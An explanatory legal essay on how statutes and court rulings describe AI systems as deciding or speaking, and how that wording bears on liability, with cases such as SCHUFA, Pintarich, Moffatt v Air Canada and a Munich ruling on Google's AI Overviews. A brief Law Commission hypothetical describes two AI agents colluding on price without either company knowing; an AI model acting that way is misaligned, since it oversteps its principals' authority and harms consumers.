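# Agentive language about AI in statutes and judgments, and its effect on liability

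## How law assigns responsibility for machines

Agentive language about AI is wording that makes an AI system the doer of an act. Legislators, judges and regulators increasingly write that a system "decides", "acts" or "knows", and they call systems "agents", "tools", "products" or "drivers". Some lawyers think this wording helps companies escape blame, while others think a court will identify the responsible company whatever verb a statute uses.

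Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score and she does not get the loan. One employee might write "the system rejected the applicant", and another "the bank rejected the applicant using a score". Both could pass as accurate descriptions of the same event. The first is agentive language, because the software is the doer. The second is instrumental framing, which describes a system as a thing that people make and use, such as a tool or a product. If a third employee writes that the system "knew she would default", that is intentional framing, which describes a system through mental states such as wanting, knowing or intending.

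Agentive language and intentional framing often occur together, but they are separable. "The lift stopped at the third floor" presents the lift as the doer without implying that it has a mind. The difference matters in law because some rules depend on who did something and others on what someone knew or intended.

### Three senses of "agent"

In grammar, the agent is whoever or whatever brings about the event that the verb describes. It is not always the subject of the sentence: in "the applicant was turned down by the bank", the subject is the applicant and the agent is the bank. Linguists associate the role with volition, perception and causing a change in something else, but a noun can fill it with only some of these. A storm, for example, can destroy a roof without volition. So a reader cannot tell from the grammar of "the system rejected the applicant" how much volition the verb implies.

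In computing, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this definition from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in, as a chess program does. The newer term "AI agent" means software that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human review. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an AI agent that books a holiday by picking a destination, searching for rooms, buying the flights and downloading the boarding passes.

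In law, agency is a relationship between persons. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, it arises when a principal and another person both agree that the other person will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. A legal agent is a person or company that can act for a principal and bind it. A purchasing manager who signs a supply contract within her authority binds her employer to it, and ordinarily owes nothing under the contract herself. She also has a duty of loyalty to her employer, which means putting its interests before her own.

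Software cannot agree to anything, so it does not fit this definition, even if a company sells it as an "AI agent". Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even as a go-between. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate the computing sense of "agent" with the legal one, partly because agency law disciplines human agents with penalties, such as lost pay or personal liability for an unauthorised deal, and a program has no pay to lose.

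### Developers, deployers and users

Several people and companies are involved in any AI system. The developer builds or substantially changes a model or system. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to work under its own authority, and the user is the person who gives it a particular instruction. For the rejected loan applicant, these might be a software firm, the bank and a loan officer, although one company can fill more than one role.

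The Law Commission describes AI supply chains in which separate firms prepare training data, adapt a general model to one job, or write the software around it. It considers the duties each firm owes to a stranger at the end of the chain "presently unclear".

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to clarify who is liable for AI harms under English law. It is a statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. English courts have cited the group's earlier statements on new technology, but its statements don't bind judges. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises the conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* (2026). According to that summary, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of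 a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

### The parts of a liability claim

Between the firms in a supply chain, contracts usually settle who bears a loss. A stranger to those contracts has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, and most often on the tort of negligence. A claimant in negligence must show that:

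- the defendant owed her a duty of care;
- the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- the breach caused the harm, which ordinarily means that the harm would not have happened but for the breach;
- harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

The Law Commission applies these elements to a hypothetical case in which a household robot, rigorously tested and compliant with every standard, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can discover why. The exact mechanism does not have to be foreseeable, so it is probably enough that a robot sharing a floor with a baby might hurt it somehow. Even very small risks can be foreseeable, so it may not help the defendants to argue that nothing similar happened in an enormous number of tests. The claim may well fail on breach, however, because the family cannot recover damages in negligence if the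 defendants took every reasonable precaution.

Causation raises two further difficulties. If nobody knows why a system produced an output, the claimant may struggle to prove that better training or testing would have prevented it. The defendant might also argue that the unpredicted output was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between the original carelessness and the harm. Agentive language could help the defendant here, because "the system acted on its own" already sounds like a break in the chain. English courts sometimes relax the "but for" test to the claimant's benefit. Where several parties' breaches contributed to one harm, proof that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage can be enough. *AI and liability* (2026), a commentary on the Taskforce's statement by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the statement's drafters see no reason in principle why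 this could not extend to AI.

Under strict liability, the producer of a defective product must pay for the injury it causes, however careful the producer was. The infant's family might succeed on this basis if they can show that the robot was defective. The loan applicant could not use the same route against the scoring firm, even if her kind of loss qualified, because, according to Whittaker, the British statute currently covers AI only inside physical products, and software alone is unlikely to count as "goods".

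Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, based on one's relationship to that person. An employer is liable for torts that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The wrong must be a person's, so on the analysis of Lavy and colleagues, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. A bank can still be vicariously liable for a loan officer who misuses one. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, are "non-delegable", meaning that whoever owes them remains responsible for their performance no matter who or what does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya, a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

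For most crimes and a few civil claims, the prosecutor or claimant must also prove a mental element (intention, knowledge or recklessness). A witness commits perjury only if she knows that her statement is false or does not believe it to be true. The Law Commission notes that when a defendant has used an AI system, the defendant's knowledge matters and the system's "knowledge" is irrelevant. If the defendant is a company, prosecutors usually have to find a human being whose state of mind counts as the company's.

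A liability gap is a harm for which nobody is legally responsible. The Law Commission thinks autonomous systems could create such gaps but won't necessarily do so. It also points out that many harms involving only humans already leave nobody liable, so a gap is a reason for reform only if it defeats the purpose of the liability rules.

### Three ways a word can matter

A word in a statute can be trigger wording, which determines whether a legal duty applies. For example, a law might entitle loan applicants to an explanation whenever a system "decides" on their application. A bank whose officers sign off on every low score could argue that the officers decide, so it owes no explanation. The agentive verb would then narrow the duty, although the applicant's experience would be the same either way.

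A word can also form part of an attribution rule, which determines whose act, statement or knowledge something counts as in law. Soh points out in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023) that such rules are everywhere and have never required the responsible person to have performed the act. A company can be liable for what its employees do, a landlord for a tenant's nuisance, and the keeper of an animal for its bites. Some attribution rules are deeming clauses, which treat something as true for legal purposes whatever the facts. For example, a deeming clause can treat a computer's output as an official's decision.

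Agentive language in some statutes may well make companies easier to hold to account. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives the example of American statutes on electronic commerce, which recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" without human review. A business cannot avoid such a contract by saying that nobody there intended it, because its decision to deploy the software for transactions counts as the intention. Similarly, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to deny responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

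Finally, a word with no formal legal effect can affect how a judge or juror sees the facts. Soh draws on attribution theory, the psychological study of how people explain events. The theory describes dispositionism, the habit of explaining behaviour by the actor's character and overlooking the actor's situation. Applied to software, this habit leads people to see the system as the source of the harm and overlook those who trained, configured and deployed it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. Talk of the car's "poor judgment" draws attention away from the company that developed or operates it.

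Soh finds the same shift in legislation. In 2017 the European Parliament compared AI systems to Frankenstein's monster and suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In 2020 it declared this unnecessary, because what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The technology had not become simpler in between, and Soh attributes the reversal mainly to a different picture of what an AI system is, though expert criticism of the 2017 proposal must have contributed too.

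### The argument that wording creates gaps

Critics of agentive language are making an argument with four steps:

1. Legal texts describe AI systems as actors.
2. People who apply those texts then look to the system as the wrongdoer, or demand a mental state that only a person can have.
3. Nobody can sue the system or collect damages from it.
4. Responsibility therefore falls on nobody, or on the wrong party.

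*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy can obscure the distinction between generating an output and deciding to use it. Brookings recommends that legislators reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that produces legal or material effects. It expects precise wording to improve outcomes only "at the margin".

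Whether legal texts describe AI systems as actors is a simple question of law that can be answered by reading them, and many clearly do. Even the definition of AI that the Law Commission borrows from the OECD lists "decisions" among a system's outputs. However, that is a weaker claim than saying that the system decides, and a careful judge could treat such a "decision" as one more piece of information for the bank to act on.

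Agentive wording raises both psychological and legal questions about how people apply a text. Experiments can test whether the wording draws a judge's or juror's attention towards the system. Whether a claimant must prove a mental state that software lacks depends on the legal rule. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind. A seller who was privately joking is bound by a contract if his words and conduct looked serious, and courts convict companies, which have no minds. This argument is persuasive for contract but less so for crimes that require actual knowledge. In another of the Law Commission's hypotheticals, a company's AI system sends false statements to investors and no employee reads them first. Prosecutors might find nobody who knew the statements were false or recklessly ran the risk that they were, and then there is no crime. Rewording the offence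 in instrumental terms would not change this, because the knowledge would still be missing.

Hardly anyone disputes that, under current law, nobody can sue an AI system. The European Parliament's proposal to recognize "electronic persons" would have changed this, but it never became law.

Whether nobody is responsible depends on which other legal routes remain open. *Who is responsible for agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests that existing doctrines "hit a dead end" when an AI agent acts on its own algorithmic "will", a word that itself attributes intention to the system. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, takes nearly the opposite view. According to the Law Gazette, he said at the statement's launch that in practice someone has always decided to deploy the system, and that this decision is usually the cause of the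 harm. California's legislature has gone further with AB 316, which bars defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Psychology partly determines whether responsibility falls on the wrong party. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 36% of mock jurors put some blame on the AI itself. Once they learned that the AI could not bear fault, they often shifted that blame to the victim or the user.

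A weakness of the whole argument is that a liability gap may have nothing to do with wording. Lavy concedes that a victim may go without compensation where deployment was reasonable, where strict liability does not reach pure software, or where causation is too hard to prove. Of these, only the limit on strict liability depends on a word, and that word, "goods", is not agentive. The family of the injured infant faces the same difficulty in proving breach whether their lawyer writes "the robot hurt the child" or "the manufacturer's product hurt the child". To show that agentive language causes a gap, a critic needs a case in which changing only the words would change who pays.

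This is easy in the loan example, because the bank chose the score and the cut-off, and "the bank rejected the applicant" leaves out nothing important. It is harder with AI agents. The Law Commission imagines two agents, working for rival companies, that collude on price without either company knowing. "The companies fixed the price using software" correctly identifies who started the software, but it also suggests a plan that nobody at either company had.

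## When a system "decides"

A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down usually needs a statute that entitles her to an answer. Most such statutes apply only when somebody has made a certain kind of "decision". The parties then argue over what counts as a decision, who made it and how much a human was involved.

### The verbs in five laws

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than the other main texts to stating that software decides. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This definition determines whether the Act applies, but the word "decisions" adds little to its scope because the definition also covers software that only recommends. The Act places duties on companies, mostly the deployer and the "provider", which develops a system or puts it on the market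 under its own name. In Article 86, on the right to an explanation, the deployer makes the decision and the system only supplies an output.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not describe machines as making decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) read this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data.

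The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they replace a general ban with a general permission, subject to safeguards. Public Law Project used agentive language to defend the individual, objecting in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose the right not to have computers "make significant decisions about our lives", except in decisions that use especially sensitive data.

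California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, first proposed to cover technology that serves to "execute a decision" or to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* recounts that businesses complained this would catch spreadsheets and calculators, and that the governor urged caution. The final definition, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Under this wording, the business makes the decision even when no human takes part. Changing "facilitate" to "replace" excluded far more systems than any change of grammatical subject could have.

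The CPPA also deleted its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms "AI" and claim an exemption. The CPPA disagreed, because the definition depends on what a technology does, whatever its seller calls it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined a high-risk system as one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making," a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly repealed that Act before it took effect and replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. California's rules start on the same day.

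The new Colorado Act covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The main duties apply when a deployer uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a loan, a job, a home or public benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) highlights these verbs, which can bring a tool within the Act even if it doesn't decide anything by itself.

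| Law | Who decides, according to the text | What triggers the duties | Who owes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Decisions" are one kind of system output; elsewhere the deployer decides | The definition of an AI system, plus the kind of use | Mainly provider and deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody in particular | A "solely" automated decision | Controller |
| UK Act of 2025 | Nobody in particular | No "meaningful human involvement" | Controller |
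| California's rules | The business | Technology that replaces human decision-making | The business |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | The deployer | Output that "materially influences" a decision | Deployer, and developer for documentation |

Colorado also offers a small example of how grammar can affect the arguments open to a bank. Under the Act, a bank must explain a refusal within thirty days of making the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), instead starts the thirty days when the technology "makes a consequential decision". This difference has no legal effect, because the summary isn't law. But if the legislature had enacted the summary's wording, a bank could have argued that its officers, not its software, make its decisions. A court might well have rejected that argument, but under the enacted wording the bank can't raise it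 at all.

The applicant cannot recover damages under the Act, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it. If the applicant sues for discrimination under another Colorado statute, liability can be divided between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Using the technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" liability for either of them.

### A credit score as a decision

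SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

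If SCHUFA was right about this, OQ had no effective way to get an explanation of her score. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA would not owe her this information because it had not made a decision. The lender might owe it, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the term broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. On effects, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that where a lender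 "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision. It added that a narrower reading would leave a "lacuna in legal protection", in effect a liability gap.

This moved the decision, and with it the duty to explain, from the bank to SCHUFA, which had the information. It also meant that if SCHUFA's own process is automatic, the involvement of a loan officer at the bank cannot take SCHUFA outside Article 22 by defeating the word "solely". The Court consistently treated a company, not the software, as the decision-maker.

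Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to firms that only supply scores. (In America, *Mobley v. Workday* raises a related question about a supplier of hiring software.) A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) questions whether a score is so clearly a decision, and notes how much the Court relied on the German court's account of what lenders do. That doubt is fair, because one bank might refuse everyone below a certain score while another treats the score as one factor among ten. The same score would then be a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. But if the Court had ruled the other way, nobody would have had to explain anything to OQ.

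### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, lost a large sum because judges read the same word narrowly. He owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest, and an officer called Celantano discussed the case with both men. Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the resulting letter, which offered to accept A$839,115.43 by a set date, a figure it described as "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and refused to waive most of the interest.

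In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Pintarich still lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer, Celantano, had reached no conclusion about the waiver and wrongly believed he had no authority to grant one. The trial judge had likewise looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis by the officer and found none, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

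Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was on his desk, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a mistyped version and signs it unread. That official has made a decision, even if not the one he intended. Kerr also wrote that complex decisions made without human thought were "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

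Kerr's approach would not necessarily bind an agency to every software error, such as a faulty template that waives interest for thousands of people. Kerr noted that Australian law sometimes allows an agency to disregard a legally flawed decision and make it again, and that the tax office had chosen not to argue this. The majority's approach can also hurt citizens in more ordinary cases. If software refuses someone a benefit and no official ever forms a view, she may have no decision to challenge, only a failure to make one. On balance, the dissent looks like the better rule for automated government, but it did not prevail. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

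### Treating a program's output as an official's decision

Australia's Parliament can avoid the problem with a deeming clause. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's. Similarly, section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for a program to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own.

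These clauses use agentive language, since the program "makes" the decision. They are also attribution rules that make the minister clearly responsible for the result, so someone whom the program turns down can challenge the result as the minister's decision.

A deeming clause helps only with the powers it covers. The provision on waiving tax interest had no such clause, and one might not have helped Pintarich anyway. The template program never assessed his request and only put figures into standard text. A tax office lawyer could have argued that the program made no decision either, so there was no decision to attribute to anyone. A safer clause would cover any output that an agency sends in its own name, whether or not anyone would call it a decision.

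Reform proposals have gone beyond individual clauses. In 2023 a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024.

### Should only people and institutions "decide"?

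Brookings proposes reserving "decide" for people and institutions. Systems would instead "classify", "score" or "rank", and the text would name whoever sets the threshold and determines how to use the output. For example, "the bank refused everyone who scored below 600" includes a cut-off that "the system decided" omits.

Most of the laws above would already pass or nearly pass this test. Brookings itself observes that many state laws specify who must test, disclose and monitor. The EU's definition fails the test, but deleting "decisions" from it would barely change anyone's duties.

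The SCHUFA case shows a problem with the proposal. In the wording Brookings recommends, SCHUFA produces a score and the bank decides. SCHUFA made that argument in its defence, and accepting it would have left OQ without an explanation. The Australian tax office also relied on a narrow, human sense of "decision", and neither institution blamed a computer. If a duty depends on who "decides", an institution can avoid the duty as easily by reserving the verb for people as by applying it to a machine.

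Brookings has a good answer available, which is its own advice to name the responsible company at each point in the supply chain. Colorado's legislature did roughly that. A developer must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and the deployer must explain the system's role to the applicant. Nobody has to settle whether the developer "decided" anything. (OQ might not have learned much more in Colorado, though, because the Act protects trade secrets.)

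A statute can cover outcomes that no human considered without saying that a system "decides". It needs some word for the event that triggers the duty, but "refusal" or "output" would do, so defenders of the agentive verb are only partly right that legislatures need it. The Australian clauses could provide that whatever the program issues "has effect as the minister's decision", without saying that the program decides anything. Brookings is right that drafters can do without the verb, but replacing it achieves little unless they also choose the right event to trigger the duty and the right company to bear it.

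### The token reviewer

If a duty applies only when no human takes part in a decision, companies have a reason to involve a human. Suppose the bank has an officer confirm every refusal. She confirms 240 in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each file, and she has never overruled a score. If a court read "solely" in Article 22 literally, her confirmation would end the applicant's rights under that article, although the applicant would be no better off for her involvement.

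The word "meaningful" in UK law is meant to deal with this. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a technology body for London's local authorities and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Two minutes probably isn't enough for that, but the word leaves room for argument, which a minister may be able to settle by regulation. The parallel UK provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as Parliament amended them in 2025, also contain a deeming clause. It lets the minister make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A generous regulation could make the two-minute review count as meaningful involvement in law.

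Under the California regulator's test, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. The bank can provide the knowledge through a training course and the authority through a memo. Only the analysis takes the bank much time, and it will be the hardest part for outsiders to check. According to the National Law Review, a company with enough human involvement avoids the compliance duties entirely. That may encourage some banks to employ real reviewers, which would be good for applicants. But an applicant at a bank that avoids these duties has no right under the rules to a notice or an opt-out, so she will have difficulty finding out whether the review was real.

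In Colorado, human review is mainly a remedy. An applicant who gets a bad outcome can ask for it, and the deployer must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, must look at the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A system may still fall under the Act even if a person reviews its output before the decision is made. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that the system did not materially influence the decision if its staff examined every output alongside the inputs and used their own judgment.

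The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would make that argument harder. As Seyfarth describes them, the rules create a presumption of material influence when a system scores or ranks a person, the decision-maker looks at the result, and the outcome is consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The company can rebut the presumption.

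Business groups dislike this presumption, which survived into the October interim draft. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks the department to narrow it. The presumption is blunt, because it applies equally to an officer who studies a file for an hour before agreeing with an accurate score and to one who clicks without reading. But the bank knows what its officers did and the applicant doesn't, so it seems reasonable to make the bank prove it.

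### Which step is the decision?

All of this assumes that someone can identify the decision, which becomes harder if the bank hands the whole job to an AI agent. Over two days, the agent might collect the applicant's records, discard a payslip as unreadable, pick a scoring service, flag an old address as suspicious, calculate what she can afford and send her a refusal. There could be hundreds of such steps, with no employee reviewing any of them.

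Australian courts ordinarily review only a decision that is "final or operative and determinative", and not a conclusion reached as "a step along the way". The trial judge in Pintarich's case used this test, but the appeal judges found it of little help in working out whether a decision existed at all. Under this test, the AI agent's reviewable decision would be the refusal. The refusal is the step that affects the applicant, but she may learn from an explanation of it only that she could not afford the loan, when the actual mistake involved the payslip a day earlier.

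The reasoning in SCHUFA would allow her to look for the decision at an earlier step. If a missing payslip leads to refusal in almost all cases, then discarding the payslip plays a "determining role" and is arguably a decision in its own right. But steps often matter only in combination. The missing payslip and the old address might each be harmless alone but lead to refusal together, in which case neither is determining.

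An applicant in Colorado would not have to choose, because any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome is enough. The draft presumption also covers output that screens what a human decision-maker sees. This would help the applicant if an officer approved the final refusal, because the officer's file would come from the AI agent without the payslip. In California, a human reviewer must also consider other relevant information, but she couldn't consider the payslip if she didn't know it existed.

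A bank might try to avoid Colorado's Act by splitting the work among separate programs. The Act excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review. An AI agent that also calculates what the applicant can afford does more than that. But if the bank bought five programs and only one produced a score, it could claim the exclusion for the other four, including the one that lost the payslip.

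The bank also needs to know what happened before it can explain it. Colorado deployers must keep for three years the records reasonably necessary to show compliance, but the Act's examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of fixes, not a log of every step. The draft rules are stricter. According to Fisher Phillips, a deployer that cannot explain how the AI materially influenced a decision would breach its duty to explain. In practice, a bank that uses an AI agent would have to record the agent's steps as they happen, including the documents it discarded.

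## When a system "speaks"

An AI system can also cause harm by producing a false statement. Suppose the loan applicant had read in an answer from the bank's chatbot that she could send a missing payslip after the deadline, and the bank then refused her because the payslip was late. To recover anything, she would ordinarily have to show that the bank made the statement, and often that the bank was careless. The bank might reply that the words came from the chatbot, from the firm that built it, or from nobody in particular. Since 2024, courts in Canada, Germany, China and the United States have reached different results on such defences.

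### A chatbot on an airline's website

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers. According to its chatbot's answer, a customer could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and claimed the reduction within the 90 days, but did not get it. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

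Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Lenczner Slaght, puts the amount in dispute at roughly C$900. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all of this. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

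The case became famous for the phrase "separate legal entity", which the tribunal used to summarise the airline's argument about its chatbot. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) reproduces a BBC report that wrongly attributes the phrase to the airline. In the passage that Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, quotes, the airline argues that it isn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal comments that "in effect" this makes the chatbot a separate legal entity, and calls the submission remarkable. An employee argued the airline's case, and Lenczner Slaght could not tell whether that employee was a lawyer. So the episode is weak evidence that large companies plan to blame their software in court.

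Vicarious liability would have defeated the same argument about a human employee, so calling the chatbot a "servant" or "representative" would have helped Moffatt. The tribunal described the chatbot more plainly, as "just a part of Air Canada's website", and held the airline responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

This made the statement the airline's, but did not establish that the airline had been careless. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, but gave very little reasoning, which Sookman regrets. He thinks the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot, but it offered no evidence about the chatbot. It also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. With more money at stake, a company would probably have produced both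 the evidence and the terms, and might also have brought the chatbot's supplier into the case. Lenczner Slaght notes that Ontario's courts have not decided whether such a supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot did not use AI. If so, he writes, the case shows nothing about how the law will treat AI chatbots. That seems too strong, because the tribunal's reason for holding the airline responsible does not depend on how a chatbot generates its text. The finding of carelessness is different, because a company can read every scripted answer before publishing it but can't read every answer a language model might produce.

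### Google's own words

A search engine is a harder case, because its operator can argue that it only passes on what others have written. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court considered Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. Two connected Munich publishers objected to overviews from January. When a user typed the name of their online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". One overview then began "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publishers with unrelated companies and "subscription traps", listed the features of the alleged scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

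The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

Under German law, someone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's reputation must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. But operators of ordinary search engines don't have to act until they learn of an obvious violation, because they only make other people's pages findable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in 2018, reasoning that nobody can expect a search company to check the whole web in advance.

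Google asked for the same treatment, and the Munich court refused. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, partly because they contained newly worded assessments of the search results and arranged those results under headings that appeared in none of the sources, but mainly because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google had to accept its output as its own. The court also thought Google could compare an overview with the linked pages.

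The court then considered what would happen to the publishers if Google won. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to withdraw a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The CJEU had used a similar argument about a gap in protection when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision.

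The judgment is full of agentive language. In one sentence, the judges describe the AI as the author that "creates" the statement, but they still hold Google responsible for it as the provider.

Google's main defence was that the links showed where the information came from and that users know not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The court replied that a speaker stays liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German press law already protects people against false headlines, because many readers never get to the article. An overview can likewise be understood on its own, and these overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. It did not have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the text would have changed the result.

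The court described the system differently when it considered free speech. Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law protects even when they are unreasonable. But this opinion was the "result of an algorithm" and not a conviction that anyone had formed, so Google's interest in expressing it carried less weight. (In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American judge also declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.) The court could consistently treat the words as Google's own for liability but hardly its own for free speech, since a newspaper can be liable for a misprint that expresses nobody's view, though Google could fairly complain about the difference. The opinion also rested on false facts, which was another strong reason to rule against Google on this point.

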